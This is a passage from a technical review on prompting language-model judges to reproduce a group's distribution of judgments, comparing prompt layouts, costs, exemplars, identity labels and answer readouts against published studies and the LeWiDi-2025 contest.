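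Most later in-context methods take other approaches. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues have a model compare responses on a set of fine-grained attributes. *ValuesRAG* retrieves cultural and demographic information based on the World Values Survey, and *PICACO* deals with prompting a model to follow several conflicting values at once. In their review of work up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani still use SPICA as their example of in-context alignment that accounts for groups.

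### Three layouts for the same judgments

Suppose members have said whether they accept two replies, one about assisted dying and one about cremation. Half the members accept both and the other half reject both. The developer can put these judgments into a prompt in three ways.

| Layout | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Group shares | 50% of members accept reply 1. 50% accept reply 2. |
| Many members in one prompt | Member 1 accepts reply 1 and reply 2. Member 2 rejects reply 1 and reply 2. And so on. |
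| One prompt per member | In one prompt, this member accepts both replies. In another, this member rejects both. The developer pools the judge's answers afterwards. |

In a second group, the two answers are unrelated. A quarter of its members accept both replies, a quarter reject both, and half accept only one. As in the first group, 50% accept each reply, so a judge given only these shares can't tell the two groups apart. If the developer asks how many members accept both replies, the right answer is 50% for the first group and 25% for the second.

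The loss grows quickly with the number of cases. For ten yes-or-no judgments, group shares supply ten numbers, but it takes 1,023 to describe how often each combination of answers occurs. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) faced the same gap in *Prompts to Proxies*, where they generated a pool of simulated people and weighted them so that their combined answers matched a population's known shares. The method cost about $0.80 per survey and carried over fairly well to new questions, but they note that more than one mix of simulated people can fit the same shares.

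Putting many members into one prompt preserves the links between each member's answers only if the prompt identifies who gave each answer. Unlabelled lines such as "a member accepted reply 1" contain no more information than the share of members who accepted each reply, and they take up far more space. The prompt will also contain contradictory judgments, which may make it harder to use. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found that examples with mutually consistent answers made models more stable and more accurate on survey questions. That favours prompts built from one person's answers, though models generated the answers in those examples.

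The links may not matter much for a single new reply, because the target is still just the group's shares. They matter when the developer wants to know who is unhappy. If half of the denomination's members reject each of ten replies, the same half may be rejecting all ten, or every member may be rejecting about five.

### Whether models reproduce the links

Williams and colleagues tested this with 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including men, Germans and conservatives. They gave a small model, Phi-3, each group's label and compared it with versions fine-tuned on Reddit posts by each group. For every pair of questions with ordered answers, they calculated the correlation between the groups' average answers. They then scored how well the pattern of correlations in the models' answers agreed with that in the real data, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

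The labelled model scored 0.16 on links and the fine-tuned versions 0.09, while two random halves of the human data scored 0.999 against each other. The fine-tuned versions scored lower on links even though they came closer to the groups' shares on individual questions.

But these correlations are between group averages. They can show that groups which value family more also respect authority more, but not whether the same people hold both views. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) prove in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* that shuffling each question's answers among a group's members leaves the score unchanged. Shuffled human data would score a perfect 1, even if none of the shuffled respondents resembled a real person. The two imaginary groups above would also score the same as each other.

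Kumagae and Kaneko therefore compared whole respondents. They had six models answer 100 questions as people with given demographics, and measured how far each real person's answers were from those of the most similar simulated person. They divided this by the distance from real people to their nearest real neighbours, so a score of 1 means the simulated people match the real ones as closely as another human sample would.

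| Source of simulated people | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model of shares and pairwise links | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than a statistical method that ignores links. The statistical methods had an advantage, since the researchers fitted them to the same people they were tested on. But these methods can't rate a reply that no member has seen, which a judge needs to do. When a model saw all of a simulated person's earlier answers rather than at most three, its score improved in every test but never reached that of the statistical model with links. The model itself had generated those earlier answers, so this is only indirect evidence for filling a prompt with one real member's judgments.

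Labels make simulated people's answers on unrelated issues too strongly correlated. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, these correlations were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong as real people's. Adjusting the answers to match each party's real distribution of answers did not fix this. Adding randomness weakened the correlations, but then one of the models was much less consistent than people when asked the same question twice.

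Answers linked by member contain the missing information. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, fine-tuned one model on separate answers and another on complete questionnaires, then combined them. They measured the links with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers to related questions rise and fall together. With 1,000 training respondents, the combined model matched the shares just as well as the model trained only on separate answers, and its average error in alpha was 0.07 instead of 0.41. A prompt may not work as well as fine-tuning, but the result suggests keeping a record of which member gave which answer, even if the first version of the judge uses only shares.

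### What the prompts cost

At 150 tokens each, enough for a short question, a short reply and a rating, 2,000 judgments take 300,000 tokens. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million tokens, including them in the prompt costs $3 per verdict. The table assumes 100 members have each rated the same 20 cases and the new reply and instructions add 300 tokens to each prompt.

| Layout | Tokens per verdict | Cost per verdict | Cost of judging 10,000 replies |
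|---|---|---|---|
| Group shares | 3,700 | $0.04 | $370 |
| One prompt, each case written once with 100 ratings below it | 13,000 | $0.13 | $1,300 |
| One prompt, case text repeated for every rating | 300,000 | $3.00 | $30,000 |
| One prompt per member | 330,000 | $3.30 | $33,000 |

Most of the 300,000 tokens are repetitions of the same 20 cases. Writing each case once, with the numbered members' ratings listed below it, uses less than a twentieth of the tokens and still shows which ratings came from the same member. This saving disappears if every member has rated different cases. One prompt per member uses the most tokens in total, but each prompt has only about 3,300 tokens, so a cheaper model with a short context window can handle it.

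Reusing the same exemplars for every reply can reduce these costs, because many providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt when they have recently processed it. Retrieving new cases for each reply usually loses that discount. Costs also rise if the judge answers many times as one member and each answer is added to the prompt, because the total length then grows with the square of the number of questions, as Kumagae and Kaneko point out.

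Members' time can be cheaper than the tokens. Chen and colleagues paid $12 an hour, and a typical participant rated 75 replies in half an hour, so each rating cost about 8 cents. At that rate, 2,000 judgments cost $160, less than 54 verdicts from the 300,000-token prompt. Asking 25 members about each new reply would cost $2, a dollar less than asking the judge. Platform fees would add to the cost of members' ratings, and members of a small denomination would be harder to find than Democrats and Republicans.

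## Exemplars against labels in matching a whole group's answers

When researchers added five exemplars to a label, most models matched the group's real answers more closely. The gain was small on American political questions and larger on questions that divide countries. Exemplars also show a model how people use the answer scale, so part of the gain may be unrelated to the group's values.

### What a judge can learn from exemplars

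Suppose the prompt shows, for each of five earlier replies, the percentages of members who rated it poor, acceptable or good. The judge can learn the answer format from these examples, which is three percentages that add up to 100. It can also learn how members usually rate replies, for example that they rarely call one good and almost never all agree. Finally, it can learn what members value, such as replies that mention a dying person's family. Only this last kind of learning steers the judge towards a value system.

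Exemplars can make a judge much better at matching a group's answers by teaching it how often members give each answer, even if it learns nothing about their values. Suppose members split 60/30/10 percent across three answers when rating a reply, and a judge given only the group's label predicts 90/5/5. The total variation distance between the two is 0.30. If the exemplars average 50/30/20 and the judge predicts that average for every new reply, the distance for this reply falls to 0.10, even though the judge ignores what the reply says.

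Control prompts can separate these effects. The distances below are imaginary.

| What the prompt contains | What the judge can learn | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | Nothing from exemplars | 0.30 |
| Label and five replies with random percentages | Format | 0.28 |
| Label and members' real percentages, shuffled among the five replies | Format and frequencies | 0.20 |
| Label and the general public's percentages for the five replies | Format, frequencies and what most people value | 0.17 |
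| Label and members' own percentages | All of these and what members value | 0.14 |

Only 0.03 of the 0.16 improvement between the top and bottom rows depends on the ratings being the members' own and not the public's. A developer who compared only those two rows would credit the exemplars with the full 0.16. Even the 0.03 may partly reflect members using the scale differently from the public. The control also works only with replies that members and the public rate differently, because if they rate the five replies alike, swapping the ratings should change nothing.

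### Five exemplars on three kinds of question

Meister and colleagues compared labels with exemplars on three sets of questions:

- 100 questions from American surveys, answered by Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people.
- 100 questions from international surveys, picked because countries disagreed strongly on them.
- 235 books from a New York Times list. The researchers had 346 people read summaries of 26 books each and rate how likely they were to read them, on a four-point scale. The groups were Democrats, Republicans, men and women.

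GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B, and Anthropic's Haiku and Opus estimated each group's answers. The label prompt named a group, such as Democrats, whose answer the model had to simulate. The exemplar prompt kept that label and added five similar questions with the group's true percentages. The researchers used embeddings to find the ten most similar questions, then kept the five with the most distinct answers. Surveys often contain near-duplicate questions, and without the second step a model could have copied the percentages from one.

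The table shows the total variation distance for answers the models stated as percentages, averaged over the five models. The last column shows the score for giving every answer the same share.

| Questions | No label | Label | Label and five exemplars | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American surveys | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| International surveys | – | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Books | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

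On the American surveys, the label reduced the distance by 0.18, and adding exemplars reduced it by only another 0.03. The exemplars barely changed GPT-4's distance (0.181 to 0.179) and helped Opus the most (0.238 to 0.146). The survey questions are contentious, and the models probably already had a good deal of information about the groups' views on them. Part of the label's benefit may also come simply from making clear that the task is to estimate a group's answers, since the prompt without a label mentioned no group.

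Exemplars helped more on the international questions, where they cut the distance by about a quarter and every model improved.

Labels had their worst results on books, where they made all five models less accurate. Exemplars more than offset this loss, but the models still did only slightly better than equal shares. The data leave little room to do much better, because each group gave only about 18 ratings per book. Even a perfect estimate of what all Democrats think would miss the recorded shares by roughly 0.15. Still, the exemplars closed only a small part of the gap between 0.22 and 0.15.

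Rating a chatbot's reply is probably more like rating a book than answering a political question, because people rating a reply or a book react to a particular text and show their values only indirectly. Meister and colleagues suggest that this indirectness made the models harder to steer on books.

### Correcting a stereotype about readers

In the book data, models given only the label "Democrat" seem to have exaggerated how keen Democrats are on reading. Their simulated readers were "very unlikely" to read a book 13% of the time, compared with 33% for real Democrats, and "very likely" to read one 25% of the time, compared with 12%. The exemplars greatly reduced this error.

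These figures are averages over all 235 books, so the error is in how often the model predicts that people would accept a book. A model can correct it by learning that people turn down most books, without learning which books Democrats prefer. So although the result is good evidence that exemplars weaken a stereotype, it only weakly supports the claim that they teach a model the group's taste.

Exemplars also helped people. When Meister and colleagues had crowd workers estimate the groups' answers to the American questions and the books, exemplars reduced the workers' average distance from about 0.31 to 0.28 on the survey questions and from about 0.28 to 0.24 on the books. So the percentages contain useful information and don't only correct a quirk of language models, although people can pick up frequencies too. Workers who belonged to a group did not estimate its answers significantly better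 than outsiders did, which suggests that a developer can't replace a survey of members by asking one member what the others think.

GPT-4 did better than the crowd workers on these two sets of questions, with an average distance of 0.204 compared with their 0.250. The researchers don't consider this much of an achievement, because people are known to be poor at guessing what others believe.

The experiment always paired exemplars with a label, so it shows that exemplars add something to a label, but not that they can replace one. The exemplars gave the group's percentages rather than individual members' judgments, and there were never more than five. The researchers also didn't try another group's percentages or shuffled ones, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the group's values.

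### How the answer is read out

How researchers extract a model's answer can matter more than what they put in the prompt. Meister and colleagues used the probabilities of the answer letters, a written sequence of 30 sample answers, and percentages the model stated outright. These are the distances, averaged over all three question sets and over prompts with and without exemplars.

| Model | Letter probabilities | 30 sample answers | Stated percentages |
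|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Opus | – | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Haiku | – | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Anthropic did not provide letter probabilities for its models. For the other three models, letter probabilities gave worse results than giving every answer an equal share, which scores 0.36. Switching from letter probabilities to stated percentages reduced GPT-4's distance by 0.32, about eight times as much as adding exemplars did.

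Letter probabilities do badly because models put nearly all the probability on one or two answers. Temperature scaling can flatten them by raising every probability to the same power and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The researchers chose the power that best fitted the real answers, which gave this method an advantage. Even so, GPT-4's distance fell only to 0.27, still above its 0.23 for stated percentages, and Llama's hardly changed.

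The readout even affects whether exemplars appear to help. The arrows below show the change from a label alone to a label with exemplars.

| Model and readout | American surveys | Books |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, letter probabilities | 0.34 → 0.52 | 0.47 → 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5, stated percentages | 0.29 → 0.28 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B, letter probabilities | 0.46 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.63 |
| Llama 3 70B, stated percentages | 0.23 → 0.21 | 0.26 → 0.21 |
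| GPT-4, letter probabilities | 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.68 → 0.65 |
| GPT-4, stated percentages | 0.18 → 0.18 | 0.25 → 0.21 |

Meister and colleagues report that when models wrote sequences of answers, exemplars significantly helped all of them except GPT-3.5. When GPT-3.5 stated percentages instead, exemplars reduced its distance from the group's answers by about a fifth on the international questions and slightly on the other two sets. When the researchers read its letter probabilities, exemplars made it much worse on the American surveys.

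### What stated percentages leave out

All five models in that study date from 2023 or 2024. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) reused the earlier study's questions and both kinds of prompt with six models, including the newer GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to find out whether a model's stated percentages describe the answers it would give.

The percentages a model states for a group's answers often disagree with the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters. In a separate test on the World Values Survey, three models received a country's name. For 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one whose letter had the highest probability. A judge could therefore estimate that most members would call a reply acceptable, but call it poor when asked for a one-word verdict.

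The stated percentages matched the countries' answers better overall, with alignment scores of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for letter probabilities. But neither was consistently better at picking a country's most common answer. The stated percentages scored higher because their spread was closer to that of people's answers. Entropy, which is higher when answers are more evenly spread, averaged 0.77 for people, 0.83 to 0.87 for stated percentages and 0.17 to 0.51 for letter probabilities.

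A good score may therefore mean only that the model and the group both spread their answers widely. When OLMo 3.1 stated percentages without being given a country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to its answers among 66 countries and regions, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options.

Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two readouts:

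$$D = w\,D_{\text{letters}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{stated}}$$

If a judge's letter probabilities are 90/10/0 and its stated percentages are 40/45/15, giving the letter probabilities a weight *w* of 0.1 produces a mixture of 45/41.5/13.5. The top answer is now "poor", which matches the judge's actual verdicts, but the mixture is only 0.05 away from the stated percentages. Across six models given labels, the mixture's top answer matched the model's most probable letter 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages alone. However, the mixture was slightly further from people's answers, at a distance of 0.338 compared with 0.288.

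The best readout depends on how the developer uses the judge. If the judge's shares will be soft labels for training a reward model, the developer can ask for percentages. If the judge will issue single verdicts, the developer needs to test those verdicts, because a judge that gives good percentages can still give bad verdicts.

### A test in which exemplars did harm

An earlier experiment found that exemplars made the match worse. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, tested two small models on survey answers from 22 American groups and 14 countries. For each group they tried three wordings of a label and reported the best. Their exemplar prompts left out the group's name and gave its percentages for 15 other questions with Alpaca 7B and 20 with Llama 2 13B.

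On the American questions, labels helped a little, while exemplars left both models further from the groups' answers than an ordinary prompt with no information about the group. The results for the countries were similar. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the exemplar prompt differed too much from the models' training text.

The layout may well be the cause. The exemplars showed percentages, but the instruction told the model to select one option as if it were a member of the group, and the researchers then read its letter probabilities. With this same readout, exemplars worsened the results of GPT-3.5 and, on books, Llama 3 70B. The models were also much weaker than GPT-4 and had no label to help them interpret the numbers. All of these conditions differ from those in Meister and colleagues' experiment, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they do show that adding real judgments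 to a prompt doesn't guarantee improvement.

Fine-tuning a model on the same amount of data, one group's 15 or 20 questions, worked better than any of the prompts. Fine-tuning it to use exemplars from many other groups worked better still on the American questions. So a model may fail to use exemplars that contain enough information to help.

The best results came from the researchers' own method, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adds a small second network. The steps are:

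1. The language model turns each question and possible answer into an embedding.
2. The small network receives some of these embeddings with the share of the group that chose each answer.
3. It predicts the group's shares for the remaining questions.
4. In training, it practises this on many groups. The researchers then test it on groups it has not seen.

This beat the next-best method by 7.1% on the American questions and 8.4% on the countries. Adding the group's name didn't help, and in one set-up the alignment score fell from 0.946 to 0.926. But the groups all answered the same survey, so the network could learn from other groups how people usually answer a question. A developer has no such answers for a new reply that nobody has rated, so the high scores are weak evidence of how well 15 exemplars would work for a judge.

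### How far a correction of the spread can go

The real shares of a group's members who gave each answer can also improve a model's answers without being included in the prompt. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys about health, American public opinion and values. They compared labels with a statistical correction applied after the model answered.

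The correction is a regression fitted to many pairs of numbers, each made up of the model's share for an answer and the group's real share. If a model gives 60/20/20/0 where the real shares are 25/50/10/15, the pairs are 60 and 25, 20 and 50, 20 and 10, and 0 and 15. The regression converts each new share from the model into a corrected one, and the results are rescaled to sum to 100%. It uses no information about the question, the answer's wording or the group. The researchers fitted one regression for each combination of survey, model, prompt type and readout, and used it for all the groups.

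The table gives alignment scores out of 100 for the strongest model in each of five families, averaged over the three surveys.

| How the model answered | No label | Label | No label, corrected | Label, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 80.1 | 81.1 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Five answers to one prompt | 64.0 | 64.0 | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| One answer to each of five rewordings | 64.1 | 66.4 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

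Labels added between 0 and 2.3 points, while the correction added about 5 points to stated percentages and about 20 to sampled answers. Part of the larger gain arises because five samples can't represent a spread of answers accurately. Across all 15 models, the correction raised the score in 94.8% of settings, by an average of 16.3 points. One to ten real group distributions could be enough to fit a useful correction.

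Such a correction can't convey what a group values, because it treats every group and question alike. It mostly fixes a model's tendency to give some answers too much weight and others too little. This shows how much a score can rise without any steering towards a value system, though it doesn't prove that exemplars work in the same way. A developer who has members' percentages for ten replies should try them in a correction as well as in a prompt. If the prompt does no better than the correction, the judge has probably learned little about the members' values.

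The correction improved the match for some groups and worsened it for others, as might be expected when one formula serves all of them.

Labels are no more dependable in reward models, which are used to train chatbots. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested reward models on American survey questions and found that most ranked answers better without a label than with one.

### Exemplars that give only the majority answer

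*Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2025) provides better evidence that the content of exemplars matters. Choenni and Shutova turned World Values Survey questions into 237 statements with a choice of two words, such as "I [agree/disagree] that immigration increases the crime rate." Each prompt included five statements completed with a country's majority answers, in the same language as the new statement to be completed. The test compared this prompt with one that had no exemplars, so it doesn't show whether exemplars work better than naming the country.

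Without exemplars, Llama 3 8B at least sometimes missed the American majority answer on 117 of the 237 statements. Exemplars raised its share of majority answers on 73% of those 117, left it unchanged on 9% and lowered it on 18%. The other four models were tested in the same way.

| Model | Improved | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 9% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 14% | 16% |
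| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70% | 17% | 14% |
| Command R | 65% | 27% | 8% |
| BLOOMz | 51% | 13% | 31% |

These percentages overstate the overall benefit because they cover only statements on which a model had already made a mistake, and leave out those on which exemplars could only do harm. Chance would also produce some improvement, since a model that gave the majority answer in nine of ten tries may give it in all ten the next time. But chance can't explain the results for Command R. It was usually wrong in nearly every try, and where exemplars helped, they often removed all of its errors.

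The method also worked in other languages, but results varied widely between models. In Romanian, Llama improved at matching Romania's majority answers on 76% of the statements it had got wrong. In Indonesian, BLOOMz improved on 51% but got worse on 39%.

With Llama, exemplars that shared words with the new statement worked better than random ones from the same country. Random exemplars also show the format and roughly how often people agree, so the extra benefit must come from something more specific. Shuffling the exemplars did not change the share of statements that improved.

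The model's own explanations suggest what that something might be. Given five statements about immigration, Llama described the speaker as generally positive about immigration and rejected the claim that it increases terrorism. In another case, it inferred that the speaker trusted courts and police but not the press, banks or parliament, and concluded that they would not trust the government. Sometimes it reported only a surface pattern, such as agreeing because the earlier answers had agreed. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers.

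A model can make sensible inferences of this kind without having learned a country's particular values, because most people who welcome immigration in one respect welcome it in others, wherever they live. Choenni and Shutova did not test for this by using exemplars from another country as a control.

Exemplars of this kind would also mislead a judge meant to match the spread of members' answers, because "agree" could mean that 51% of a country agreed or that 95% did.

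### Other people's answers to the same question

The exemplars so far show how one group answered different questions. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) instead showed models how different people had answered the same question. Each prompt described a person's age, sex, race, education, work and income, and asked for their likely answer. For 37 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, each prompt also included the profiles and answers of 20 earlier respondents. For 46 questions from a national health survey, it included those of 15.

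These exemplars mainly give a rough estimate of how often people choose each answer, since a share estimated from 20 people can easily be off by 10 percentage points. The 20 opinion exemplars came from surveys between 2000 and 2021, so they could be out of date on subjects where opinion has since changed. Everyone received the same 20 exemplars for a given question, whatever their profile.

The researchers did not rely on the predictions alone. They combined them with real answers in a method called prediction-powered inference:

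$$\text{corrected average}=\bar f_N+\left(\bar Y_n-\bar f_n\right)$$

The first term is the average prediction for a very large number of people, *N*, whose answers are unknown. The part in brackets corrects that average. It is the average real answer of the *n* people who took the survey minus the average prediction for those same people.

A developer could use the same method with a judge. Suppose the judge rates 60% of 10,000 replies as poor. Members rate a random 200 of the 10,000 and call 45% of them poor, while the judge calls 58% of the same 200 poor. The judge is 13 points too harsh, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 47%. This corrects the average but doesn't correct the judge's verdicts on individual replies.

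Better predictions reduce the number of real answers the method needs. If predictions explain a proportion *R*² of the variation in answers, *n* respondents provide about as much information as *n*/(1 − *R*²) would without predictions. The best language model increased the effective sample size by 2.8% for opinions and 2.6% for health, which implies that it explained less than 3% of the variation. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier surveys increased the effective sample size by 7.5% and 12.2%.

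Some of the uncorrected averages were far from the survey's own. The largest error from a language model was about one standard deviation for opinions and 1.4 standard deviations for health. Wei and Zhu did not compare prompts with and without exemplars, so it is unclear whether the exemplars helped, or by how much.

Language models were more competitive when few real answers were available. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rate their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers. A statistical model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people and 0.46 after training on 1,000. Wei and Zhu could train a conventional model on past answers because surveys repeat the same questions year after year, but a developer can't do this for a new chatbot reply, which has no earlier ratings.

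## Prompts built from one member at a time and then pooled

Instead of asking a judge what a whole group thinks, a developer can ask it about one member at a time. For the denomination, the procedure would be:

1. Put one member's past ratings of chatbot replies in the prompt.
2. Add the new reply and have the judge predict how this member would rate it.
3. Do the same for other members, each in a separate prompt.
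4. Average the predictions.

If $q_m(k)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to rating *k* in member *m*'s prompt, the estimate from *M* members is

$$\hat P(k)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m(k)$$

No single prompt has to represent the group's disagreement. If the judge is certain that 60 of 100 members would rate the reply poor and that the other 40 would rate it acceptable, the average is 60/40. The method therefore suits language models, which make one-sided predictions, and it keeps different members' contradictory ratings out of the same prompt. But it works only if a person's past judgments help predict their next one.

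### How much past answers reveal about a person

Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) ran an early test in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*. They sampled 100 people for each of 15 topics from OpinionQA, the collection of Pew survey answers that Santurkar and colleagues had compiled. They set aside a fifth of each person's answers on the topic, at most 16, as past opinions and used a version of GPT-3 to predict the rest. Some prompts included all the past opinions, and others included only those most similar to the new question.

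| Information about the person | Exact answer correct | Correct after merging similar answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Demographics and ideology | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Eight most relevant past opinions | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Demographics, ideology and all past opinions | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Demographics, ideology and eight most relevant opinions | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Labels raised accuracy by 4 points and eight past opinions raised it by 9. Adding the labels to those opinions raised it only 2 points more, so the opinions already supplied much of what the labels could. Three relevant opinions did nearly as well as eight. With everything in the prompt, the model still got almost half the answers wrong.

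The benefit of adding eight past opinions to the labels depended heavily on the topic. Accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.63 on guns, but only from 0.51 to 0.52 on political views, perhaps because the labels already included party and ideology. It fell slightly on automation.

Past ratings of texts also help, but less. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, predicted how toxic individual people would find a comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. Each person in their data had rated 20 comments, so a prompt could include at most 19 of that person's other ratings. The researchers tried two prompted models and a small network trained on embeddings of the same information. The table shows the average error in points on that scale.

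| Information besides the comment | Mistral, prompted | GPT-3.5, prompted | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Past ratings | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Demographics and past ratings | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Survey answers | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Past ratings reduced the prompted models' errors by 0.05 to 0.06, compared with 0.02 for demographics. Adding demographics to past ratings made all three systems worse, although demographics helped when the survey answers were also included. The survey asked, among other things, which forums people used and whether they thought toxic content was a problem. These answers helped the prompted models as much as past ratings did, so a developer might get a similar benefit from a short questionnaire. The trained network's lower errors suggest that prompting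 left some of the information unused.

### Whether it helps to know why

A rating of "poor" doesn't show whether a member disliked a reply's theology or its tone. In *PRIMEX*, Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek (2025) tested whether stated reasons help predict a person's other answers. They asked 858 Americans 30 questions from three Pew surveys and had them explain nine of their answers in writing. GPT-4o then predicted the other 21 answers.

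| Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 42.4% |
| Demographics and nine opinions | 45.2% |
| The same, with reasons written by a model | 46.3% |
| The same, with the person's own reasons | 48.1% |

The reasons improved predictions about as much as the nine opinions had. A version of GPT-4o trained to write plausible reasons from a person's demographics and opinion achieved more than a third of that gain without the person's own words. Some explanations made predictions worse. The most useful explanations were more than twice as long as the least useful and had more in common with the questions to be predicted.

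Opinions and reasons stopped helping much when the topic changed. In a second test, the prompt contained ten answers about food and medicine, three of them with reasons, and the model predicted answers about economic inequality and America in 2050. Accuracy was 39.2% with demographics alone, 39.8% with the ten opinions added, and 40.2% with the reasons added too. The last increase was not statistically significant. A member's ratings of replies about fasting may therefore be little help in predicting how they would rate replies about assisted dying.

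### When a true answer misleads

A past answer can also lead the model to a wrong prediction. In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, a Black Democrat had said that "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well. Given only the person's demographics and ideology, the model correctly predicted that they would call themselves a supporter of the Black Lives Matter movement. Given past opinions as well, it predicted the opposite. Hwang and colleagues attribute this common kind of error to the answers' shared wording, "does not describe me well".

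Wrong assumptions about which opinions go together can do more damage. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer. Without information about individuals, Jev estimated that 61% of respondents to a 2017 survey would see men and women as similar in workplace abilities, close to the real share of 63%. For respondents who had described themselves as having traditional values, Jev estimated 16% for men and 20% for women, but the real shares were 56% and 62%.

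So one real answer can trigger a stereotype, just as an identity label can. Giving the model several varied judgments from the same member should make this less likely, because each answer then has less influence. However, Wu and Xiao gave the model only one answer at a time.

### A contest in predicting disagreement

These experiments mostly measured how well a model predicts individuals. In 2025 a competition called Learning With Disagreements also tested the next step, from individuals to the spread of a group's answers. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe its four datasets:

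- **Irony:** 506 people judged whether replies on social media were ironic, in nine languages.
- **Sarcasm:** 872 people rated replies from 1 to 6.
- **Paraphrase:** four people rated how far two questions meant the same, from −5 to 5.
- **Inference:** four people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Teams predicted each person's rating in one task and the spread of ratings for each item in a second. The three highest-ranked teams in the second task all derived the spread from predictions about individuals.

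The system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) was the overall winner of both tasks. For each rater, the prompt contains a description of the task, the rater's demographics and as many of their past ratings, chosen at random, as fit into 3,000 tokens. That came to about 16 ratings for irony, 35 for paraphrase and 29 for each of the others. The system averages the model's probabilities for each permitted answer over the people who rated the item. For sarcasm and inference, it mixes this average with the average of the model's single best guesses, a mixture that had worked better in development.

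Sorensen and Choi's system uses training as well as prompting. They trained a base model, Gemma 3 12B, first on more than 40 other datasets with a method called Spectrum Tuning and then on each competition dataset. In both stages, they trained it to predict each answer from the exemplars before it.

They then removed parts of the system one at a time. In each cell below, the first number is the error in predicting individuals and the second is the distance from the real spread. Lower is better for both, but the units differ between datasets, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

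| Version | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 / 0.422 | 0.156 / 0.746 | 0.119 / 1.20 | 0.270 / 0.449 |
| No demographics | 0.295 / 0.430 | 0.156 / 0.751 | 0.122 / 1.17 | 0.268 / 0.458 |
| Only one exemplar | 0.305 / 0.448 | 0.185 / 0.851 | 0.216 / 2.27 | 0.321 / 0.484 |
| No extra training | 0.336 / 0.507 | 0.192 / 0.959 | 0.129 / 1.21 | 0.243 / 0.427 |
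| Most common answer or spread every time | 0.316 / 0.518 | 0.239 / 1.17 | 0.362 / 3.23 | 0.345 / 0.595 |

Removing demographics made a significant difference only for irony, and that difference was small. Cutting the exemplars to one worsened all eight results, seven of them significantly. On paraphrase, where raters may differ widely in how they use an 11-point scale, it nearly doubled both errors. This happened even though the prompts for that dataset included an ID for each rater, so the model could in principle have used what it had learned about that person in training.

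But the row with one exemplar describes a model that had been through both stages of training, so it doesn't show how much exemplars help an ordinary model. The row without extra training is closer to what a developer would get by prompting alone. On paraphrase and inference, this version did about as well as the full system. On irony, with about 16 exemplars, it was worse at predicting individuals than always giving the most common answer. (The two datasets where training made no difference had only 50 test items each, so small effects would be hard to detect.)

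DeMeVa, the runner-up team in both tasks, put only ten of each rater's judgments into its prompts. Leonardelli and colleagues report that stratifying the examples to include different kinds improved the system more consistently than picking random or similar ones. The team also got comparable results on sarcasm by fine-tuning a much smaller model.

The contest was easier than a developer's task because every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, and the systems were told who had rated each item, so they could average over exactly those people. A developer has to average over a sample of members, which may not represent the rest.

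### Choosing a few prompts to cover many members

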